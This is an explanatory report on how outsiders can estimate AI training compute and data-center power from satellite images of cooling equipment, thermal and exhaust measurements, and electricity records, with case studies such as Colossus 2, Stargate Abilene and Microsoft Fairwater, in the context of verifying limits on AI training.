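# How visible power, chips and capital are from outside, and what that means for verifying limits on AI training

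## What an outside observer is trying to measure

Outside observers of AI training try to measure how much computation a company or state puts into new AI models without taking its word for it. This matters most for proposals to limit training by law or treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that states may refuse to hold back their own AI work if they cannot trust that rivals are holding back too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes hardware as the natural thing to monitor because anyone can copy data and algorithms, but large-scale computation needs a lot of physical equipment. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

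### From money to computation

An AI model is a very large, structured set of numbers called parameters. In a training run, a developer feeds the model data and the computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model performs well. Every adjustment takes arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and one such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine can do each second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week of running.

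Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, now takes around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) calculates that if everyone on Earth did one operation a second, this would take about 400 million years. The largest training run of known size was for Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes much of the public data on AI hardware, estimates that it took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models with no published figures probably used more than Grok 4.

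One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, would need about 8,000 years at full speed to do that much arithmetic, so developers run hundreds of thousands of chips side by side. Each H100 cost $34,000 at release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The chips also need buildings, cooling and a power supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center estimates assumes $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. Developers can also rent chips, in which case the spending appears in the developer's accounts while the chips are in another company's building.

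Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI sets at 1.979×10^15 FLOP/s for the 8-bit arithmetic that it believes most frontier training uses. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts 1.112 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The number of physical chips there is much smaller because they are newer Nvidia models that are faster than the H100.

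A data center's power can be measured at several levels. IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment use, which Epoch estimates at 946 megawatts (MW) for Colossus 2. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), so a site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 needs 120 MW. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Yearly averages are lower than peaks because hot days need the most cooling, and Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. The chips themselves draw much less than the full IT power, and Ostrovsky notes that less than half of a site's electricity reaches them.

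The last link is utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 30 percent utilisation, the A100 in Heim and Koessler's example would do about 5.7×10^19 FLOP in its week. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from most of its data.

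Epoch AI has estimated the energy use and cost of training Grok 4. It starts from an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which would keep 100,000 chips busy for a little over 100 days. Each chip draws at most 700 watts. Epoch multiplies by 2.03 for the other hardware, by 1.2 for PUE and by three quarters because average draw during training is below the peak, which gives 310 gigawatt-hours. It puts the cost at $490 million. The estimate of H100-hours rests largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch says are often vague, so the figures derived from it are uncertain too. An outsider with no such statements has to work backwards from dollars or megawatts to FLOP, guessing at every step.

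### Why rules count operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or of computing speed, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain speed.

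Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as help someone hack a power grid. Training compute serves as a proxy for capability because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts data, and better prediction tends to bring wider abilities. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, that it is inexpensive to calculate, and that an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Capability tests come later, when the model already exists, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that they miss failures nobody thought to test for.

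Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and it gets rougher with time. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) collects estimates that put the reduction at between 3 and 60 times a year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest of those rates, or in seven months at the fastest. Developers can also copy a strong model's abilities into a cheaper one by training on its outputs (distillation), or let a finished model reason for longer on each question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both among the ways that capability can grow faster than training compute. It also quotes a 2024 critique by Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

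Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had misread what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should be a first filter that picks out models for closer study, and should not by itself decide what a developer must do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise advises against using training compute alone. The filter argument is a fair defence of the EU's rule, but it does not apply to a pause, an agreed halt to AI training above a stated threshold. Other checks can catch a dangerous model that a filter misses, whereas under a pause the threshold determines which training is allowed.

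Barnett, who works from a proposed treaty of this kind, says such a threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models below the line are harmless. Watching chips and megawatts helps with the first condition but not the second, which depends on the state of algorithms. It also doesn't help much once a dangerous model exists, since by Barnett's figures a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

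### Capacity and use

An outside observer may be trying to measure a site's capacity, which is how much computing it could do, or its use, which is how much it did. A rule can address either one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts violations this way, into unauthorised data centers and unauthorised training runs. Most of what can be seen from outside, such as cooling units or a large order of chips, is evidence about capacity, while a limit in FLOP is a limit on use.

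Colossus 2 illustrates how much a site's capacity for training can differ from the training it actually does. If the whole site worked on a single run at 30 percent utilisation, it could match Grok 4's total training compute in about nine days and cross the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in a little over four hours. It could also spend the year answering customers' questions without ever starting a large run, and the buildings would look the same.

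The evidence so far suggests that big training runs use a small share of the industry's capacity. Sites rarely run at full power, and Epoch AI estimates that their average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and development and serving users. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock market filings disclose the totals, they estimate 12.3 and 22.6 percent. If OpenAI's share stayed the same in 2025, final runs accounted for only about 5 percent of its computing by cost. Three companies is a small sample, and the share by FLOP is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently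 than final runs do. Some of the remaining spending also went to training, for small experiments and unreleased models. Still, an observer who assumed that all of OpenAI's capacity went into one model would have overestimated the computing used to train it by a factor of ten or more.

### What an observer can reach

Arms control distinguishes declared facilities from undeclared ones. A data center is declared if its owner or government has reported it to a monitoring body, and undeclared if nobody has. Monitors know where to find a declared site, and they need to establish that the computing done there matches the operator's account. They also have to show that there are no undeclared sites anywhere in the country. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate goals and hold that verification needs both.

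Verification methods also differ in whether they need the other state's consent. National technical means are methods that a state can use without the other side's cooperation, and Wasil and colleagues list five for AI: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and developers need the inspected state's consent. Other methods, such as chips that report their own location, need agreed rules about hardware. The methods that need no consent are available now, but they are coarse. Wasil and colleagues caution that energy measurements may catch only large violations. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, most of which involve access to the chips or to the people who run them.

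Private researchers work under similar limits. Epoch AI finds data centers through commercial satellite images, local permits, news reports and company statements. It estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch focuses on the largest and newest sites. But most companies in the database had no reason to hide their data centers, and many published the documents that made the estimates good. A state breaking a treaty would not publish such documents, so Epoch's accuracy is closer to a best case than to a forecast of how well monitoring would work against a state trying to evade it.

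### Five questions for any signal

Satellite images, utility records, customs data and company accounts are very different kinds of evidence. The same questions apply to all of them:

1. Does the signal show that something exists, whether a building, a stock of chips or a training run?
2. How much of it is there?
3. Whose is it?
4. What do its operators use it for?
5. How soon does the signal show?

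Colossus 2 is one of the best-documented data centers, but outside observers can still answer some questions about it better than others. Its existence was clear from February 28, 2025, when Epoch AI recorded that land clearing had begun beside an existing building. Its size took longer to estimate. In September 2025 Epoch counted 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, which is close to the roughly 210 MW that SpaceX later gave for the first cluster in a filing for its stock market listing. In general, Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

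Identifying who owns the chips isn't enough, because the owner and the user are often different companies. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use them too. Epoch knows this from announcements and press reports, but at many other sites the rental arrangements are secret. Photographs of the roof also can't show what each tenant does with its share of the chips.

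How much warning an observer gets depends on what they are watching for. Wasil and colleagues want warning before a violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Construction can give that much warning. At Colossus 2, almost eight months passed between the land clearing and the first cluster that Epoch counts as running. But a company with a finished site can begin a larger run there without new land, chips or cooling equipment.

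## What satellites show: buildings, cooling equipment, heat and exhaust

Most public estimates of a data center's size start with a picture taken from above. A large AI data center covers a lot of land and turns almost all its electricity into heat, which usually takes a lot of outdoor equipment to remove. Epoch AI uses these pictures to estimate a data center's power in megawatts. It finds the site, identifies the equipment there, and calculates how much computing power the equipment could support.

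### Finding and recognising a site

Epoch's researchers usually read about a data center before looking for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings nearby matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana. A search for one data center can also turn up others. While tracing the parts of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

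The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels ten metres wide, which show land clearing and new buildings but not the machinery around them. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists guide with two case studies, says analysts need pixels of 50 centimetres or less to identify most equipment, and even finer ones to pick out the small fans on some cooling units. Recent commercial images this sharp cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

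From above, a data center looks a lot like a warehouse. Both are very large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for three kinds of equipment together:

- Cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top. They stand on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which are plain rectangles in a row along the side of the building.
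- A substation, where power arrives from the grid. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab covered with electrical equipment.

A building with trucks and loading bays but none of this equipment is probably a warehouse. The signs vary by country. In China, substations are often housed in buildings, and the Federation of American Scientists found the same in hot places such as the United Arab Emirates. Equipment next to a data center may belong to a neighbour.

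### From fans to megawatts

Cooling gets the most attention because it is the best indicator of power. A data center has to remove heat as fast as its chips produce it, so the capacity of its cooling equipment limits the electricity it can use. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch told 404 Media that the group often has little direct information about power, and that cooling is a useful way to infer it (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

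To build its cooling model, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked for relationships between how much heat each one removes and features visible from above. These features are the type of unit, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. For an air-cooled chiller, which gets rid of heat by blowing outside air through the unit, the estimate depends on the number of fans. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a separate model. The analyst then applies a formula:

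IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead exists because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Cooling capacity is therefore normally between IT power and facility power. Epoch calculates facility power by multiplying IT power by the PUE.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a good test of the first step. One of its buildings has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and from this the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts for every three gallons a minute.

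This match is impressive, but it confirms only that fans can be used to estimate cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts IT power at 79 MW for each building, well under half of what the towers could cool. Some of the difference may be spare capacity. An analyst who assumed that the servers needed all of that cooling would have estimated more than twice as much IT power per building as Epoch does.

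### Errors and blind spots

The manufacturers' specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the true capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it could compare the model's estimate only with another figure, such as one based on the number of chips, the estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. These comparisons make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch adjusted it using the same reference data after initially finding larger errors.

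Epoch's overall margin, a factor of 1.4 either way in about 80 percent of cases, is probably the better guide. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that is a range of about 71 to 140 MW.

The cooling model's biggest known mistake came from misidentified equipment. Epoch mistook the large fans at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled equipment, which removes much less heat for its size because it does not evaporate water. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes a sealed loop of liquid that runs through fins along the outside of the building, which are cooled by 172 fans, each twenty feet across. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates 369 MW of IT power for the site and lists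 satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip data as its evidence, but not the cooling model.

Epoch caught this error because the answer was absurd. A smaller misreading, of 50 percent for example, might have passed unnoticed.

Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans on the outside, so Epoch AI leaves them out of its cooling model. Yet one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space, but for now the main method cannot measure these buildings, which belong to one of the world's largest owners of AI chips.

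Forecasts of a site's future size are less reliable than estimates of its current size, because Epoch bases them on permits and cleared land, and plans change. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would draw 3.3 GW by late 2027, but called this figure more speculative than its others. The current projection is 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, which would be about 2.7 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2.

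Epoch AI has not examined every site. Its database covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, 404 Media reported. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites by August 2026, and by December estimated coverage had roughly tripled to 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The world total comes from Epoch's own estimates of chip sales, so any error in those estimates also affects the coverage figure. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and nearly all began operating in 2024 or later. Epoch acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

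### Six estimates for one site

Epoch AI tries not to rely on its cooling model alone. It had six sources for the power capacity of Stargate Abilene, an eight-building data center in Texas where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Some sources reported the capacity directly, and others were estimates from Epoch's own cooling and chip models. The chip model multiplies the number of chips by the power each needs in its server, then adds 14 percent for other IT equipment. Epoch trusts it more than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose how many chips a site has.

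The six values ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch compared the sources and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, rather than the midpoint of about 165 MW.

Other evidence supports this choice. The developer, Crusoe, had reported 103 MW of IT power per building, and 147 MW is 1.43 times that, close to Epoch's usual PUE of 1.4 for such companies. Eight buildings at 147 MW would need 1,176 MW, close to the 1,200 MW combined rating of the site's two substations (200 MW and 1 GW). In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, which is again 103 MW each, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The site's gas turbines would have been a poor guide to its power needs. Cleanview, an energy data company, cites permit documents that put their initial capacity at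 360 MW, less than a third of the total.

Much of this evidence came from the companies. Without disclosures from Crusoe and Oracle, analysts could still have seen the cooling units and substations, but they would have had much less reason to prefer an estimate of 147 MW to one of 190 MW.

Satellite images show when a building is finished more clearly than when it starts operating. In September 2025, cars were neatly parked beside Abilene's first building, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Epoch inferred from this that only the first was fully operational. By late March 2026, the third and fourth buildings looked complete from outside, but fewer cars were parked next to them. A month later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was running, which matches two buildings. Epoch moved its estimate of when the third and fourth would start operating to late May. It had no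 announcement about the last two buildings, so it assumed they would take seven months to get from a certain stage of construction to operation, as the third had.

The cooling equipment sometimes gives a better clue. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan can leave coloured traces in the image. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites these traces on many fans, along with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings at a Meta site are operating. Spinning fans show that a building is producing heat, but nobody has used them to measure how much.

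### Checking companies against pictures

The first of the Federation of American Scientists' two case studies is of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the builder, Khazna, announced a site of 100,000 square metres with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and said construction had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it that turned out to be the start of a road.

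In April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier shows that the builders had not finished laying the foundations and that the eastern part of the site was still bare ground. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August, though Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna had first said that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

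Pictures can therefore show that a company has exaggerated its progress. The Ajman case suggests they are less useful for discovering a site. In an image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, the only signs of development were two fenced yards and some white storage units. Someone who didn't know Khazna's plans would have had no reason to suspect a data center.

The second case is Colossus in Memphis, the older of xAI's two large data centers in the area. According to the report, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines there in 2024. By April 2025, photographs showed 35. The photographs were taken from a plane flown over the site for this purpose, although the report argues that a satellite could have counted the turbines too. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from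 October shows 12.

This check worked because the permit limited the number of turbines, which anyone with a sharp enough image could count, but a limit on training compute doesn't restrict anything that can be counted this way.

Power estimates based on equipment at the same site varied in precision. Memphis's utility had published an image marking a future substation with a capacity of 150 MW. A third substation appeared later and looked about the same size, which suggested another 150 MW, and a statement from the utility gave the same figure. Estimates from the cooling equipment were less precise, at roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The report's author had worked on Epoch's satellite analysis, so the report's favourable view of the cooling method is not independent.

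According to the report, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and the power they draw are all hard to determine from above. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity. It adds that images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of servers a hall will hold.

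The two positions are fairly close. The reply concedes that nobody can see chips through a roof, and the report itself describes images as poorly suited to finding unknown data centers or following what happens in finished ones. Epoch's later results show, contrary to the sceptics, that outsiders can estimate power capacity within a useful margin. The sceptics' doubts about chips remain, because Epoch usually infers the chip type from what the owner is known to have bought, and converting megawatts to chips and FLOP adds more error.

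### Heat

An ordinary image shows a site's capacity. Thermal cameras may show whether its equipment is running, because they record infrared radiation from warm surfaces, and equipment warms up when it is working.

The main limit of thermal satellite images has been their resolution. The thermal sensor on the American Landsat 8 satellite has pixels about 100 metres across. A large data center can appear warmer than its surroundings in these images, as one in Atlanta did in the first half of 2022, but a single pixel may cover a cooling yard, a car park and part of a roof. SatVu, a London company, sells thermal images with pixels 3.5 metres across (SatVu, 2025). About 800 of these fit inside one Landsat pixel, which makes it possible to look at separate pieces of equipment.

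In December 2025, SatVu released its best-known example, an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. SatVu did not name the mine. The Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale has a Riot Platforms mine that uses 700 MW, but this number did not come from the image.

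These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and some are overstated. The picture was about two years old when SatVu published it and described it as showing "near-real-time activity". It came from HotSat-1, whose camera had since failed, as Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported. ESA's *About HotSat-1* says the satellite worked from June to December 2023. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* also promises round-the-clock oversight "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks infrared radiation.

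A replacement, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026. Its first published images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show three energy sites, in Cuba, India and Australia, but no data centers. SatVu says it imaged the Cuban site, a refinery, two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude.

Drones can get much closer than satellites. In June 2026, Microsoft said the first facility at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin was fully operational, but one industry database still listed the halls as under construction. In August, SynMax, another seller of industrial data, flew a thermal camera over the site. SynMax presents the flight as confirmation of what was running. A drone can help settle a question like this, but a foreign government would need permission to fly one over the site, so it does not count as national technical means.

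No tested method for estimating a data center's power use from a thermal image seems to be public yet. SatVu gave no power estimate for Rockdale, and the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research. Such estimates are likely to be difficult because most of a data center's heat leaves as warm air or water vapour, while the camera measures radiation from surfaces. How warm a surface looks also depends on its material, the sun, the wind and the speed of the fans. A proper test would compare thermal images of several sites, taken in different weather, with each site's metered power at the same hour.

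Even without that test, thermal images could probably show whether a building is on or off, which would help date its operation. They would not show what the computing is for, because hot chillers look much the same whether the chips are mining bitcoin, as they were at Rockdale, or training AI.

### Exhaust

Some data centers now have their own gas power plants, which emit pollution that satellites can measure. This behind-the-meter power does not pass through the utility's meter, so measuring exhaust may be useful where utility records are incomplete. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to the plant that supplies Colossus 2. The plant is in Southaven, Mississippi, about 1.5 kilometres from the data center, and had 69 temporary turbines by August 2026.

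Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides (nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide). NASA's TEMPO instrument measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour from a fixed position above the Earth. Each pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so TEMPO can detect a rise in pollution around the whole plant but cannot distinguish separate turbines.

Average nitrogen dioxide within ten kilometres of the plant was 50 percent higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025, before the turbines started. The most polluted spot also moved from the Memphis urban area to just north of the turbines. The new turbines were the likely cause. An older power plant nearby emitted only about 20 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, and average wind speed had fallen by just 15 percent, too little to explain so large a build-up.

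To get an emission rate, they needed to isolate the plume:

1. They collected two weeks of hourly images at a time and discarded those with too much cloud or too little wind.
2. They rotated the remaining images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, and averaged them. This strengthens a plume that may be too faint to see in any one image.
3. They subtracted the pattern of pollution from before the turbines arrived, which removes most of the city's contribution.
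4. They added up the nitrogen dioxide along lines across the plume and multiplied by wind speed, which gives the amount passing each line in an hour.
5. They averaged the highest fifth of these results, because chemical reactions make the estimates too low both very near the plant and far away from it.
6. They multiplied by 1.38 to include nitric oxide, which TEMPO does not measure.

Gauld and colleagues then tested the method on seven American power plants that have instruments in their chimneys to measure emissions. The satellite estimates followed the measured emissions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77, but were too low by an average factor of 1.78, so they corrected the Colossus 2 results by this factor. The correction is large, but it is based on measurements from real plants, which makes the study more credible than an untested calculation would be.

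The plume first appeared in December 2025, when emissions were 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour. They averaged 870 ± 165 kilograms an hour after February 2026 and reached about 1,250 in August. In March, Mississippi had issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with catalysts to break down nitrogen oxides. Turbines meeting that permit would have emitted about 47 kilograms an hour, so the measured average was around 19 times as high. Construction of the permanent turbines had fallen behind schedule, and only 14 of the 69 temporary ones had catalysts by late July.

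If the plant had met the permit's standard, TEMPO would not have detected it. The random error in a single two-week estimate is about 213 kilograms an hour, more than four times the 47 kilograms expected from clean turbines. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well satellites could find gas-powered data centers in general, because the detection depended on most of the turbines being unusually dirty. An operator who installs catalysts to comply with air pollution law also unintentionally removes the signal. A data center that takes its power from the grid has no such plume, except when it occasionally runs its backup generators.

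The measurements contain some information about turbine use, which a count of turbines would not provide. Emissions rose later than installed turbine capacity, which Gauld and colleagues read as a sign that only part of the fleet was running. They calculate 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour for turbines without the catalyst, but this figure divides emissions by installed capacity, as if those turbines ran at full power all the time. It therefore cannot be used to work out how much power the turbines actually generated. That would require a separate measurement of how much each type of turbine emits at the loads it actually runs at.

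## What electricity records and grid data show

A utility meters a data center's power where the site connects to the grid, so it does not have to estimate it from fans or exhaust. For large customers, the meter usually takes a reading at least once an hour. These readings are the best evidence anyone outside the data center has of how much power it uses, as opposed to how much it could use. If a site without its own generators drew only 50 gigawatt-hours over several months, it cannot have hosted a training run like Grok 4's in that time, since that run needed about 310 by Epoch AI's estimate. But utilities rarely publish the readings. The records that outsiders in the United States can see are less detailed, and many describe a developer's plans rather than a site's actual operation.

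| Record | Holder | Public? | Detail | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter readings | Utility | Rarely | One site, hourly or finer | Almost immediate, for the utility |
| Connection requests | Utility, grid operator | Partly, often without the customer's name | Peak demand and planned start date | Years before operation |
| Load forecasts | Utility, grid operator | Mostly | A region or a utility's territory | Usually yearly |
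| Air permits | State or local agency | Yes | Each generator's size and emission limits | Normally before installation |
| Public statistics | Federal government | Yes | A utility, state or region | From a day to about a year later |

### Working without the meter

A developer applying for a grid connection tells the utility the most power the site will need. Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, notes that this figure helps the utility size its equipment but does not show how demand will vary. Company reports are even less detailed. Most of the largest cloud companies publish a single total for all their electricity, so Amazon's could include its warehouses and grocery stores. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major operators by Masanet and colleagues, who found that only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data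 centers separately from the rest of the company.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, collects most of its electricity data from power companies rather than from their customers. Its ten electricity surveys cover the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell power (EIA, 2025). Utilities report their sales every year, but as totals for broad groups of customers such as homes and industry.

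These totals can reveal a boom. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026) reports that the rise took a decade and that data centers account for 96 percent of the growth in Oregon's power sales since 2020. Single sites are much harder to see. On July 22, 2026, a power line fault caused large facilities to disconnect from the grid run by PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states. Demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), a drop large enough to stand out in regional data. A 100 MW data center starting up that day would have added only 0.1 percent to PJM's demand, an increase that a small change in the weather could have hidden.

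Researchers who want a national figure therefore have to build one from estimates. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, identified 403 very large sites with an average capacity of 39.9 MW. Their central estimate amounts to this:

403 sites × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 = about 82 terawatt-hours a year

The 0.58 is the share of its full capacity that the average site is assumed to use. Guidi and colleagues had no meter data to check this, so they also tried values from 0.48 to 0.70, which gave totals from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours. Changing this assumption alone can therefore raise the total by almost half. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's national estimates also come from a model. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from shipments of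 computer equipment and calculates how much electricity that equipment should use.

### Why connection requests overstate what gets built

Connection requests can reveal a project before anyone clears the land, but many of the projects never happen. A developer may ask several utilities to serve the same data center and build wherever power is available first. Some applicants have no customer and hope to sell a site that already has a connection. Others request more power than they initially need, because adding capacity later could mean another long wait. Serious projects also fail for lack of money, equipment or local approval.

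Applicants have little reason to leave the queue if staying costs them almost nothing. In 2025, Ohio regulators allowed the utility AEP Ohio to charge new data centers for at least 85 percent of the power they request, even if they use less. Its pending requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that similar measures are being developed elsewhere, but that the way utilities make money complicates them. Utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they have less reason to doubt a large forecast.

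The same errors get into load forecasts, because grid operators use connection requests to predict demand. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to improve these forecasts, according to *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026), a statement from EPSA, a power suppliers' trade group. For now, a request is more useful as a lead to check against satellite images than as a measure of future computing. A signed contract with a large deposit is stronger evidence but more likely to be secret.

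### The federal survey

In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged EIA to make data centers report their energy use every year. Their letter, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), notes that a 1974 law already lets EIA demand information from major energy users. The senators wanted data on hourly, annual and peak consumption, with AI servers reported separately from general cloud computing.

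In early 2024, EIA used this authority to order cryptocurrency miners to answer an emergency survey, but it dropped the survey within weeks after a mining company and a trade group sued.

With data centers, EIA began with voluntary pilots. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site. In its April reply to the senators, EIA (2026) listed the subjects:

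- annual electricity consumption and on-site generation
- the type of data center, its floor area and year of construction
- PUE, servers and cooling systems

Each company received only some of the questions. The list does not mention hourly or peak consumption, or a split between AI and other computing. EIA planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a mandatory national survey.

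On November 27, EIA proposed that national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every US data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, with about 1,400 responses a year. EIA intends to run the survey in 2027 to collect data for 2026. As of early December 2026, the form still needed approval from the White House budget office, and the public can comment until January 26, 2027. The notice does not list the questions or, despite EIA's earlier promise, state whether companies would have to answer.

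Utilities may also have to report on data centers. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report drawing on the legal site JD Supra, says Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would add computing sites to the annual form on electricity sales. EIA would then have a second account of the same sites, from the companies that sell them power.

EIA's survey would be of little direct use for monitoring AI training. EIA would publish only aggregate figures, and the confidentiality law covering the survey allows individual answers to be used only for statistical purposes, so an agency enforcing a training limit could not simply ask for them. A 100-day run could also end many months before EIA asked about that year.

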